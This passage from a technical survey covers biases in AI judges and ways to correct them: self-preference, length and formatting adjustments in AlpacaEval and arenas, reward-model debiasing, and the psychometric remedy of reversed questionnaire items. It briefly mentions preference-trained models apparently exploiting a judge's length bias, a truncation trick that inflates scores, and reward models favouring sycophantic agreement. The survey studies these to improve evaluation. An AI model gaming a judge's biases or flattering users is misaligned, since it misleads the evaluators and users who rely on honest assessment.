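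Mahbub and Feng also had each judge paraphrase the rival answer into its own style. This increased both self-recognition and the preference for the judge's own wrong answer, even though it should have removed the remaining clues. Once both answers shared a style, the judge apparently chose the one it agreed with. Style also mattered. When the experimenters swapped the two explanations, the three stronger judges became more likely to accept the correct answer if it came with their own explanation.

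Researchers can check a paraphrased program more reliably than paraphrased text, because they can run both versions. Mahbub and Feng had a model restyle wrong solutions that two Llama judges had written, and discarded the 2% of rewrites that changed the program's output. After the restyling, Llama-3.3-70B picked GPT-4o's correct solution over its own wrong one in 50% of cases, up from 39%, while Llama-3.1-70B stayed at 37.2%.

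Rewriting both answers in the same style had a larger effect in *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The paper measures self-preference as the win rate that a judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that a panel of other language models gives them. When DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in an "attractive" style, self-preference fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. It fell by about 30% and 40% in two models with further training.

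Some of that reduction may be unrelated to authorship. If the panel gives a model's answers 30% of wins and the model picks winners at random when it judges, it will give its own answers about 50% and appear to have 20 points of self-preference. Rewriting that made the answers more equal in quality would move the panel's figure toward 50% and shrink the score, even though the model was still picking at random. Chen, Wang and colleagues report that the rewriting hardly changed the meaning, but small corrections can matter in a close comparison.

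### Bias, shared errors or real quality

Shared errors explain part of a judge's preference for its own answers that remains after paraphrasing. A model that misread a passage when answering will probably misread it again when judging, and will then prefer the answer that repeats its mistake. A paraphrase that preserves meaning cannot remove this preference. The preference comes from the judge's beliefs about the subject, which an evaluator should not want to remove because the judge needs them to recognize correct answers.

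A re-analysis by Żatuchin (2026), *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, fits this explanation. In data from Laurito and colleagues, five models chose between human and machine descriptions of the same products, papers and films. Both descriptions covered the same facts, so a judge had little reason to agree more with its own text. The own-model advantage was 1.9 percentage points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in a design that could reliably detect 3.4 points. In data from Tan and colleagues, where models judged passages that restated their own beliefs about a question, the advantage was 14.8 points.

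But shared errors don't explain everything. When Roytburg and colleagues compared a judge's wrong answer only with other models' responses that gave the same wrong answer, the results were similar, though less precise. The remaining effect could come from the explanation or its style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by having ten models judge sets of story requirements that models had picked from a common list. Self-preference disappeared when the judges didn't know which model had made each selection. It returned when the selections were labeled. Judges raised the scores of selections marked as their own and lowered those marked as another model's, whether or not the labels were true. An evaluator can remove such labels completely without changing the answers.

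For unlabeled answers, the safest remedy is to use judges from other model families and, where possible, check verdicts against known correct answers. Judges from different families may still share a preference for machine-written text. In the data Żatuchin re-analyzed, all five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human ones 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark with three judges from different companies, acknowledges that comparing the judges can't detect a preference all three share.

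## Adjusting for length and formatting

An evaluator can swap the order of two answers without changing their text, but changing an answer's length means adding or deleting words. Those words may be padding, or they may be an extra step or warning that makes the answer better. Evaluators therefore usually adjust the verdicts instead, by estimating what the judge would have chosen if both answers had been the same length.

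### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval, a benchmark from 2023, compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. GPT-4 Turbo judges each pair by giving the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the model's win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark randomizes the order of the answers but originally did not adjust for their length, because its developers had found that people also preferred longer answers. It later turned out that models could gain far more from longer answers with this judge than they probably would with people.

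To correct this, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

log-odds that model m beats baseline b = (θ(m) − θ(b)) + φ · tanh(d/σ) + (ψ(m) − ψ(b)) · γ(x)

The θ terms measure the general quality of the two models. In the length term, d is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, σ is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is how strongly the verdicts follow length. Because tanh levels off at −1 and 1, the first thousand extra characters count for more than the third thousand. In the last term, γ(x) is the difficulty of the instruction x, and the ψ terms let difficulty affect the two models differently, for example when the baseline is unusually good at coding.

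To get the length-controlled win rate, the evaluator sets d to zero, which removes the length term, and averages the predicted probabilities over all the instructions. Suppose φ is 1 and, on one instruction, the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then 0.76. If the fitted log-odds of winning are 0.9 (a 71% chance), removing the length term lowers them to 0.14 (a 53% chance).

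The length term has to change sign when the two models are swapped, because their win rates must add up to 100%. If the term were +0.4 in both directions, two equally good models would each beat the other 60% of the time. Because tanh(−d/σ) = −tanh(d/σ), the formula avoids this and gives the baseline exactly 50% against itself.

This sign change is also why an order swap does not remove length bias. The swap reverses the length term along with the quality term, but not the position term.

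Dubois and colleagues tested the adjustment by asking models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise | Raw win rate, detailed | Controlled, concise | Controlled, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 64.3% | 41.9% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7% | 24.6% | 23.0% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 23.2% | 21.6% | 33.8% |
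| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 24.4% | 18.2% | 30.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 12.8% | 15.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% before the adjustment and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. Mixtral-8x7B's range shrank from 10.9 points to 0.2. The adjustment worked less well for the other three models. Claude 2.1's range shrank only from 15.2 points to 12.1, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's grew from 5.4 to 6.2, although it fell as a proportion of the model's scores, which were higher after the adjustment. Some of the remaining difference may be real, since a brief answer may leave out something useful.

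The adjustment also brought the ranking closer to people's votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 (p = 0.07 for the difference). Commercial models, which tended to write shorter answers, mostly moved up. The models that fell the most were open models trained on preferences, as one would expect if their training had exploited the length bias.

### Truncated answers and missing overlap

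The regression estimates φ separately for each model by comparing instructions where the model wrote relatively long answers with instructions where it wrote shorter ones. It assumes that, after accounting for instruction difficulty, the longer answers are not better than the shorter ones. Xu and colleagues' proof implies that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable.

A developer can exploit this assumption by cutting a model's answers to a few characters wherever they would lose anyway. The losses then coincide with short answers, so the regression attributes them to length and predicts many wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. They added a penalty on large values of φ so that the regression attributes poor results to the model before length. This lowered the manipulated score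 to 12.2%.

They also compared two simpler corrections. The length-balanced win rate averages the model's win rate on instructions where its answer is longer than the baseline's and its win rate on those where it is shorter. The length-normalized win rate divides the raw rate by a function of the average length difference. In the table, sensitivity is the relative spread of a model's scores across the prompts asking for shorter and longer answers.

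| Method | Points gained by truncation | Sensitivity to length prompts | Correlation with Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0 | 26% | 0.94 |
| Length-balanced | 40.8 | 15% | 0.95 |
| Length-normalized | 3.6 | 15% | 0.96 |
| Length-controlled | 8.5 | 10% | 0.98 |

Even without manipulation, the regression fails if a model's answers are always longer than the baseline's. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues, 2024) points out that the regression assumes overlap, or positivity, which here means that each model must produce both long and short answers. AlpacaEval doesn't check this. Suppose a model's answers are always 1,000 to 3,000 characters longer than the baseline's, with a standard deviation of 500. Then tanh(d/σ) lies between 0.96 and 1 on every instruction, so the length term is almost constant and can't be separated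 from the model's quality. Because φ is penalized, the regression would then attribute most of the advantage to quality.

D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect this happened in one of their experiments. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers, and its responses grew by 1,883 characters on average. Its length-controlled AlpacaEval score rose by 7.0 points, but on MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of questions with known answers, it gained at most 2.5 points on one version and 5.1 on another. Their best model on MixEval-Hard gained 7.7 and 6.0 points on those versions but only 5.1 on AlpacaEval. They did not test the explanation, but they suggest asking models for shorter or longer answers whenever overlap is missing.

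### Style control in arenas

In an arena, visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into Bradley-Terry ratings. Style control adds terms for length and formatting to that fit. It has been the default view since May 2025 on Arena.ai, which grew out of Chatbot Arena. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, used the same method in October 2026 to rate ten assistants that AI agents had trained from one base model, along with NVIDIA's own assistant built on that base. Their model is

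log-odds that A beats B = s(A) − s(B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄

The four z terms describe how the answers differ in token count and in the number of headers, list items and bold passages. Each is calculated as (f(A) − f(B)) / (f(A) + f(B)), where f is the relevant count, and then standardized. Answers of 600 and 200 tokens therefore differ as much as answers of 3,000 and 1,000. The scores s(A) and s(B) are the style-controlled ratings before rescaling. Unlike in AlpacaEval, all models share the same coefficients. The correction for a model that always writes long answers can therefore use votes about other models, but only if length affects votes equally for all of them.

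In the first round of voting, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. It won 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as the other answer and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Without style control, NVIDIA's assistant led the one trained by GPT-6 Astra by 1,182 points to 1,161, but with it they were nearly level at 1,094 and 1,095.

The agents then trained their models further on the first round's votes. In the second round, NVIDIA's assistant led the Astra-trained one by 1,134 to 1,041 without style control, but the two were again about level with style control. When the organizers arranged 65 extra battles between them, voters chose NVIDIA's assistant 39 times and the Astra-trained one 18 times. The raw rating reflects this preference, while the controlled rating predicts how voters would choose if the answers had the same length and formatting, which they usually don't.

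The corrections also varied between samples. The coefficient for length was 0.17 in the first round, where its 95% interval included zero, and 0.39 in the second. The coefficients for list items were 0.29 and 0.22, compared with 0.03 in the values Arena.ai published in 2024. The two fits used only 795 and 1,096 votes, so some of this variation is noise, but coefficients from one arena may not suit another.

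Length can also matter because short answers are incomplete. The median answer from the model trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash grew from 61 tokens in the first round to 508 in the second. Even with style control, the model's gap to NVIDIA's assistant shrank from 207 points to 35. Either the longer answers were better, or the correction was too small for the very short answers in the first round.

### The Compar:IA votes

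Compar:IA, a French government arena, also turns style control on by default. In *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent analyzed 137,113 decisive French-language votes on 116 of the arena's models. They controlled for bold text, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji. Ratings with and without this control correlated at 0.985, but 87 models (75%) shifted significantly.

These two results are compatible. The correlation is high because the differences between strong and weak models are much larger than the corrections. With so many votes, even small corrections are statistically significant. Where many models have similar ratings, a small correction can also move one of them many places. Mistral Large fell from 3rd to 24th, while GPT-5.3 rose from 45th to 27th. Adding length, vocabulary and sentence structure to the controls lowered the correlation with the raw ratings to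 0.931 and moved 36 models by at least ten places.

The data are much less informative about which feature matters. When bold text was the only feature in the fit, a difference of one standard deviation was associated with 27% higher odds of winning. This fell to 19% when the other formatting features were included, and to 11% when length and language were added as well. Long answers tend to have more formatting of every kind, so the fit divides a shared association among the features.

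A single coefficient can also hide differences between settings. In the formatting-only fit, the figure for bold text was 30% when people voted after one question and 7% after a longer conversation. People choose whether to continue, so this doesn't prove that longer conversations make them care less about formatting.

The votes also can't show whether formatting is an artifact. Models that format more had higher raw ratings, with a correlation of 0.60, but this could mean that formatting wins votes or that better models organize their answers better. Zilinskas and colleagues therefore compared the rankings with seven capability benchmarks that don't use arena votes. Controlling for formatting slightly lowered agreement with all seven, though every difference was within the margin of error. The correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of many benchmarks, was 0.717 for the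 raw ranking, 0.703 with formatting control and 0.635 with all the controls.

There is no evidence that the adjusted ranking measures capability better than the unadjusted one. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings and running experiments that vary formatting while keeping content fixed. Soumik ran such an experiment on language-model judges and found a strong preference for Markdown in most of them, but arena voters may react differently.

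### Penalties and fitted curves for reward models

A reward model's scores can be corrected too, most simply with a length penalty:

corrected reward = reward − α · length

In *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida test a length penalty with α = 0.001 per character. If two answers have equal rewards and one is 1,000 characters longer, the penalty lowers the longer answer's chance of winning from 50% to 27%. The drop is the same whether the reward model had a strong preference for length or none.

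A fitted curve lets the correction follow length bias more closely than a constant penalty per token does. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) first trains an ordinary reward model, then trains a small network to predict its rewards from length alone. In the paper's example, the predicted reward rises almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattens or dips slightly. A constant penalty would therefore keep growing with length after the bias had stopped growing.

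They then continue training the reward model to predict human preferences while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the curve. They alternate this training with refitting the curve as the reward model changes. In the table, each arrow runs from ordinary to corrected training.

| Base model | Accuracy, preferred answer longer | Accuracy, preferred answer shorter | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
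| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.7% → 73.6% | 56.9% → 65.7% | 70.1% → 69.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | 80.9% → 69.1% | 47.6% → 66.4% | 66.4% → 67.3% |

A judge that always picked the longer answer would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the second, so the drop in the first column doesn't necessarily mean worse judgment. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that zero correlation between length and reward may be the wrong target. People often have good reason to prefer more detailed answers, and sometimes explicitly ask for them. A reward model with zero correlation would then score those answers too low.

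### Overcorrection

Shinoda and colleagues' results on RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, show how a correction can reverse a bias. The better answer has the more elaborate style in the benchmark's Easy split, and the worse answer does in its Hard split. A reward model that ignored style should do about equally well on both. Besides the length penalty, the table includes locally weighted regression, which estimates the usual reward at each length from answers of similar length and subtracts that estimate. The neuron method identifies neurons whose activity tracks length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or overlap with the question, and fixes each at its median value.

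| Correction | FsfairX, Easy | FsfairX, Hard | FsfairX, overall | GRM, Easy | GRM, Hard | GRM, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% | 68.0% |
| Length penalty | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% | 84.0% | 51.3% | 68.9% |
| Locally weighted regression | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% | 69.5% | 67.0% | 68.9% |
| Neuron method | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% | 86.2% | 47.6% | 68.6% |

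Locally weighted regression nearly removed GRM's formatting bias but reversed FsfairX's, making it favor the plainer answer. FsfairX's overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed both the original bias and its reversal.

Shinoda and colleagues recommend the neuron method because it avoids this trade-off, but on FsfairX it did so by changing very little. Accuracy on the Hard split fell slightly, and when the reward model labeled pairs for training, it still chose the longer answer 63% of the time. The method was somewhat more effective on GRM, where it altered 1.7% of the neurons, compared with 0.085% on FsfairX.

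Some newer reward models already penalize verbosity, apparently because their developers tried to remove length bias from the training data. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on grade-school math problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length, and a verbose version of the correct answer that was almost three times as long. A reward model should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether the correct answer is short or verbose. An older model based on DeBERTa chose the correct answer more often when it was verbose, while several recent models chose it less often, sometimes preferring the short wrong answer.

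### Removing a direction inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct both kinds of error by editing the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a vector h from which its last layer computes the reward. They average h over verbose answers and over concise ones, take the difference, and scale it to length 1. This gives a direction p that stands for verbosity. They then remove the part of h that lies along p:

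h′ = h − (p · h) p

Like averaging over orders, this is a projection, but it doesn't guarantee invariance, because other directions may also carry information about length.

The edit reduced the verbosity gaps on the math problems. On RewardBench 2, which the experimenters had not used to find the direction, the rank correlation between length and reward fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for the DeBERTa model. The correlation rose from 0.27 to 0.31 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the models that penalized verbosity. Average accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.3%, a small enough drop to pass a test that allowed a loss of up to five points.

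The edit also helped slightly when the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to each math problem. It almost eliminated the correlation between length and reward within a problem, reducing its average strength from 0.076 to 0.007, but it raised the accuracy of the chosen answers only from 62.1% to 62.8%.

The same method reduced a bias against hedging. Before the edit, adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 points.

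Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, each answer had a label of low, medium or high confidence, and the experimenters measured the correlation between the label a reward model preferred and whether it had chosen the right answer. Removing the confidence directions raised this correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for Skywork-Qwen-8B but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for Skywork-Llama-8B. Removing only half of each component left Skywork-Llama-8B's correlation unchanged, so a developer has to tune how much to remove for each model.

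This method worked poorly on sycophancy, which here means the tendency to reward agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that each reward model answered correctly on its own and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favored the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. When removing a direction for agreement lowered this rate, it also caused problems, such as making the models less likely to agree with users who were right. A reward model needs to recognize agreement with a correct user, but it does not represent this separately from agreement with a mistaken one.

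Fein and colleagues put preference for particular models' styles in the same category. They measured how typical a text was of one language model compared with a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some models, with both positive and negative signs. They argue that removing a single direction cannot correct this preference, because a model's style is entangled with the content of its answers and depends on the prompt.

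## Reversed items and counterbalancing in psychometrics

Questionnaire designers were trying to cancel judge artifacts decades before language models were used to grade answers. Their judge is a test together with its scoring rule, which turns a person's answers into a score for a trait such as self-esteem. One of the best-known artifacts is acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content. *Assessing cross-cultural measurement equivalence taking differences in response style into account* (Billiet, 2012) reports that acquiescence has been known since 1927 and is more common among older and less educated people. The usual remedy is to pair each item with a reversed one, which states the opposite, so that agreeing with it lowers the score. A balanced scale has as many reversed items as direct ones.

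### What reversal cancels

Suppose a questionnaire includes the statements "I am organized" and "I am disorganized", with answers from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). One respondent is fairly organized, tends to agree with statements, and wants to make a good impression. This last influence on answers is called social desirability.

| | Direct item | Reversed item | Half the difference |
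|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | +0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Acquiescence | +0.6 | +0.6 | 0 |
| Social desirability | +0.4 | −0.4 | +0.4 |
| Answer | 1.5 | −0.3 | 0.9 |

Acquiescence cancels because it raises both answers equally. Social desirability does not cancel, because someone who wants to seem organized accepts the first statement and rejects the second, just as an organized person would. The algebra is the same as in the order-swap example, with acquiescence corresponding to position and desirability to the style bonus.

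The example assumes the two statements are exact mirror images. In general, half the difference equals the trait, plus half the difference between the two acquiescence effects, plus half the difference between the two desirability effects. Acquiescence therefore cancels only if it is equally strong on both items, and desirability only if both statements make an equally good impression, as "I prefer to work alone" and "I prefer to work with others" might.

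*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024) found an average desirability bias of 0.81 points when GPT-4 took a standard personality test, and 0.38 points when every item was reversed. A pure desirability bias would have stayed the same if the reversed items were exact opposites of the originals, so either they were not exact opposites or acquiescence made up part of the measured bias.

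A more direct remedy is to make respondents choose between two equally desirable statements about different traits. If desirability adds the same amount to the appeal of both statements, it doesn't affect the choice. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026), GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated the desirability of 100 personality statements from 1 to 9, and the experimenters matched statements using the average ratings. Any error in those ratings leaves some of the bias in place.

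### The two-by-two index

Mirowsky and Ross published a well-known balanced scale in 1991. It measures people's sense of control over their lives with eight items, two of each kind below.

| | Good outcomes | Bad outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Claims control | "I am responsible for my own successes" | "I am responsible for my failures" |
| Denies control | "The really good things that happen to me are mostly luck" | "Most of my problems are due to bad breaks" |

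In *Childhood school segregation and later life sense of control and physical performance*, Wolinsky, Andresen and colleagues (2012) used the index with 582 African American adults aged 58 to 74. They scored each answer from −2 to +2, reversed the four items that deny control, and added up the scores. Someone who agrees with all eight statements gets 0, the middle of the scale. The four items that claim control would alone give that person +4 out of a possible +8.

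Balancing items about good and bad outcomes can cancel a second bias. People who take credit for their successes and blame their failures on luck agree more with items that express those views, and less with items that attribute success to luck or failure to oneself. Agreeing that success is one's own doing raises the score, and agreeing that failure is bad luck lowers it, so the bias cancels if it is equally strong on all the items. A general wish to seem in control does not cancel, because it shifts the answer to every item in the same direction as the trait does.

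Acquiescence can also distort the correlation between two sets of items. Agreement with items that claim control should correlate negatively with agreement with items that deny it, but people who agree with everything score high on both. If the trait and acquiescence vary equally and independently between people, the two effects cancel and the correlation is zero. Mirowsky and Ross (1996), in *Fundamental analysis in research on well-being*, argue that this is why some researchers treated belief in personal control and belief in chance as unrelated. They also note that the tendency to agree rises with age, so a scale made only of items that deny control would exaggerate any decline in perceived control in old age.

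### Modeling the habit of agreeing

A researcher can also estimate acquiescence for each person instead of only cancelling it. According to *Recovering Substantive Factor Loadings in the Presence of Acquiescence Bias*, the usual model goes back to Mirowsky and Ross (1991) and to Billiet and McClendon (2000). It describes a person's answer to an item as

answer = λ · trait + κ · acquiescence + error

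The coefficient λ differs between items and is negative for reversed ones, while κ is the same for all items. The opposite signs of λ make the trait distinguishable from the habit of agreeing. If every item were worded in the same direction and had the same λ, a high trait level and a strong habit of agreeing would produce identical answers.

Billiet describes a test on a 1995 Belgian survey with six items about immigrants as a threat and four about distrust of politicians. Adding one acquiescence factor across both topics, with one extra parameter, lowered the chi-square measure of misfit from 431 to 193 for Dutch-speaking and French-speaking respondents together. In a Flemish sample of 986 people, the factor correlated at 0.90 with how many of 14 balanced items a person agreed with.

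Acquiescence has a small effect on a single item. In a 1999 survey, the items about immigrants had standardized coefficients of 0.71 to 0.81 for the trait, ignoring signs, and 0.17 for acquiescence. The trait therefore accounted for 50% to 66% of each item's variance (the square of the coefficient), and acquiescence for about 3%.

Acquiescence is also fairly stable over time. Billiet and Davidov (2008) followed the same respondents from 1995 to 1999, and Billiet reports a correlation of 0.56 between the acquiescence factors in those two years for 1,112 people. The corresponding correlation for perceived threat from immigrants was 0.86.

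However, an extra factor that improves the fit does not necessarily measure acquiescence. Billiet points out that if people favored one place on the printed response card, the factor would also correlate strongly with the number of agreements. But a question about decreasing or increasing immigration, which has no "agree" option, did not load significantly on the factor, and this counts against that explanation. Billiet also describes a partial failure with 2008 questions on the welfare state. A style factor again improved the fit, but three of the four topics had no reversed items, so it was doubtful whether the factor measured acquiescence.

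### Misreading and extra wording variance

Reversed items introduce their own errors, especially when respondents overlook or misread a negation. *Confidence in mathematics is confounded by responses to reverse-coded items* cites a study in which up to 53% of pupils in grades 3 to 5 misunderstood negatively worded items. It also cites another study in which agreement between positive and negative versions of the same content was only 0.35 to 0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement.

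A few careless people can also make one trait look like two. *More than just noise* describes simulations in which 10% of respondents answered the reversed items carelessly. This was enough for a standard factor analysis to reject the correct one-trait model and find a spurious extra factor.

Vispoel, Lee and Chen (2026), in *Quantifying Effects of Item Wording and Multiple Sources of Measurement Error*, measured wording effects in 1,796 university students, who twice completed a ten-item scale about their physical appearance in which half of the items were reversed. Wording accounted for 8.5% to 8.8% of the variance in total scores, split almost equally between positive and negative wording. The model treats these two effects as unrelated, so they can't cancel in the total. Pure acquiescence would cancel, so the figure mostly reflects something other than acquiescence, which reversing half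 of the items did not remove.

Van Sonderen, Sanderman and Coyne (2013) oppose balanced scales most strongly, calling reversal counterproductive in *Ineffectiveness of Reverse Wording of Questionnaire Items*. They studied 700 Dutch patients with inflammatory bowel disease who had completed a fatigue questionnaire in which ten of the twenty items described fitness instead. They counted a pair of answers as suspicious if, after reverse scoring, the two differed by at least three points on the five-point scale. On average, 5.4% of pairs were suspicious for closely matched items with opposite wording, and 5.0% for less closely matched items with the same wording. The average correlations were 0.63 and 0.65, respectively. The closely matched items should have agreed better, so reversal seems to have done some harm, but the differences are too small to support such a sweeping conclusion.

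van Sonderen and colleagues also argue that reversal only moves the error around. Someone who is exhausted and agrees with everything gets roughly the right score on a scale about fatigue alone, but a misleading middle score on a balanced one. This is true of people who ignore the content completely, because their answers contain no information about the trait. In the worked example, acquiescence only shifts an answer that still depends on the content, and then reversal recovers the trait. Which description fits better probably varies between respondents, and a balanced scale at least shows who agreed with both "I feel fit" and "I feel tired".

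Giving the same answer to an item and its reversal isn't always a mistake. Elek, Cígler and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing the psychometrics of reverse-keyed items*, give the example of a person of average height, who can reasonably reject both "I am tall" and "I am short". The same person can agree with both "I am not tall" and "I am not short", which looks like acquiescence. Half the difference between the two answers is zero in both cases, which is the correct score for average height. But an analysis that assumes a straight-line relation between trait and answer may find a second factor that doesn't exist.

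Reversed items work best when respondents are attentive and the items use clear opposites. The guidelines in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales* recommend using reversed items sparingly and warn that reversing an item by just inserting "not" is more likely to confuse respondents.

### Split-ballot experiments

In a split-ballot experiment, researchers divide a sample at random and give each half a different version of an item, so no one answers both. Schuman and Presser used this method extensively in their 1981 book *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*. In one experiment, half the respondents were asked whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and the other half received the opposite statement. A majority of each half agreed with the statement it received.

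Suppose 60% agree with the first statement and 57% with the second, and nobody is undecided. If everyone answered by content, the figures would add up to 100%. The extra 17 points are the share of people who agree with both statements, provided that nobody rejects both. The balanced estimate of support for the first statement is 51.5%, the average of the 60% who accept it and the 43% who reject its opposite.

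In a split ballot, each respondent sees only one version of an item, so no one is confused by contradictory statements. For the same reason, a split ballot can measure acquiescence only across the whole sample and can't correct an individual's score. Judging each pair of answers once in random order has the same limitation.

Researchers can also vary the order of the answer options, showing "agree" first to half the respondents and "disagree" first to the other half. This lets them distinguish a preference for the first option from a preference for agreeing. Reversing the items alone can't do this, because "agree" stays in the same position.

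The effects of question order are harder to neutralize. Schuman and Presser found that Americans were more willing to admit Communist reporters to the United States if they had just answered a question about admitting American reporters to Communist countries. The earlier question brought fairness to mind. Averaging over the two orders combines answers given in two different contexts, neither of which is clearly neutral.

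### Counterbalancing and carry-over

Repeated-measures experiments put each participant through every condition. To stop practice or fatigue from favoring one condition, experimenters counterbalance the order, so that half the participants start with X and half with Y. This fails when the carryover from X to Y is stronger than the carryover from Y to X, or the other way around.

Suppose X and Y are two methods for learning to solve puzzles, and each would give a beginner 10 points. Practice adds 2 points to whichever comes second. X also teaches a trick that adds another 4 points when Y follows, but Y teaches nothing that helps with X.

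| | Score under X | Score under Y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 10 | 16 | 26 |
| Y first | 12 | 10 | 22 |
| Mean | 11 | 13 | 24 |

The practice effect cancels, but Y looks 2 points better than X even though the methods are equally good. The error is half the difference between the two carry-over effects, so it would disappear if Y also added 4 points to X.

Comparing the two groups' totals can reveal asymmetric carry-over. Both groups did the same two tasks, so with random assignment their totals should otherwise differ only by chance. This check needs many participants because it compares different people. Experimenters can also use only the first condition each person completed, which gives the correct tie of 10 to 10 but discards half of the data.

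A Williams square doesn't automatically solve this either, because no condition follows itself. If condition X helps whatever follows it, every condition except X benefits. The design lets researchers estimate and subtract such effects, but plain averages still include them.

A language-model judge that starts each call afresh carries nothing over between calls, but within a prompt the first answer can change how the judge reads the second. If reading A first lowers B's score more than reading B first lowers A's, averaging the two orders leaves half of the difference between those effects in the result.

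### Items that are harder for one group

An artifact can also affect one group of people more than another. In differential item functioning, or DIF, people with equal ability have different chances of answering an item correctly because they belong to different groups. An arithmetic problem about baseball, for instance, may be harder for pupils who don't know the rules. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, review the methods for detecting it. In its simplest form, the model is

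log-odds of a correct answer = ability + easiness of the item + δ

where δ is the item's bias for or against the group under study, and is zero for the comparison group. If a pupil would otherwise have an even chance, a δ of −0.6 lowers it to 35%.

Different success rates alone don't prove DIF, since the groups may differ in ability. Researchers have to compare people of equal ability, but they usually estimate ability from the same test. If δ is −0.6 on every item, each answer has exactly the same probability as if the items were fair and everyone in the group had 0.6 less ability, so no analysis of the answers can distinguish the two cases. *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2021) shows that the same ambiguity remains in a more general model, even with unlimited data.

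*Optimizing Brief Assessments in Research on the Psychology of Aging* points out that making a test longer doesn't help if the new items share the bias, because the bias then makes up a growing proportion of the variance in the total score.

To break the tie, researchers need an anchor item, meaning one that they trust to be equally hard for both groups at equal ability. Wallin and Huang illustrate what happens when they trust the wrong one. In their example, three items are fair and two favor the group under study. If the groups are equally able, the same answers allow all of these readings:

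| Assumption | Items 1–3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Group's apparent lead in ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items 1–3 are fair (correct) | 0 | +0.6 | +0.8 | 0 |
| Item 4 is fair | −0.6 | 0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
| Item 5 is fair | −0.8 | −0.2 | 0 | +0.8 |

With the last item as the anchor, the three fair items appear biased against the group, and the group appears more able than it is. The answers do determine how much more one item favors the group than another. Item 5 favors the group by 0.8 more than item 1 does in every row, but this doesn't show which of them is biased.

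Without a trusted anchor, researchers can assume that most items are fair and choose the reading with the smallest total absolute bias. The three rows have totals of 1.4, 2.0 and 2.6, so this rule gives the correct one. Chen, Li and colleagues prove that the rule works whenever more than half of the items are fair and all items are equally sensitive to ability. But if three of the five items had a bias of +0.6 and two were fair, researchers using the rule would mistake the three biased items for fair ones and find a false lead of 0.6 in ability. If all five had that bias, they would find the same false lead and no biased items.

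Some procedures search for anchors by repeatedly removing items that look biased. Wallin and Huang warn that reaching a stable set doesn't prove the remaining items are fair, because each round measures bias relative to the current anchors. The evidence for an anchor has to come from outside the answers, for example from expert review of its content and translation or from interviews about how people in each group understand it. For a language-model judge, answers with trusted labels can provide this outside evidence.

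## Randomizing tasks and averaging over raters in crowdsourcing

A person who judges the same two answers twice may remember the first verdict, so an order swap works poorly within one rater. Crowdsourcing projects, which hire many people online to label data or compare answers, instead give different versions of a task to different raters and combine several people's labels for each item. In *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of social skills in language models, at least three annotators judge each pair of answers. The majority decides, and the organizers discard pairs on which all three disagree. Averaging reduces the effect of carelessness and personal taste, but it removes an artifact only if the artifact differs between raters.

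### Giving each rater a separate order

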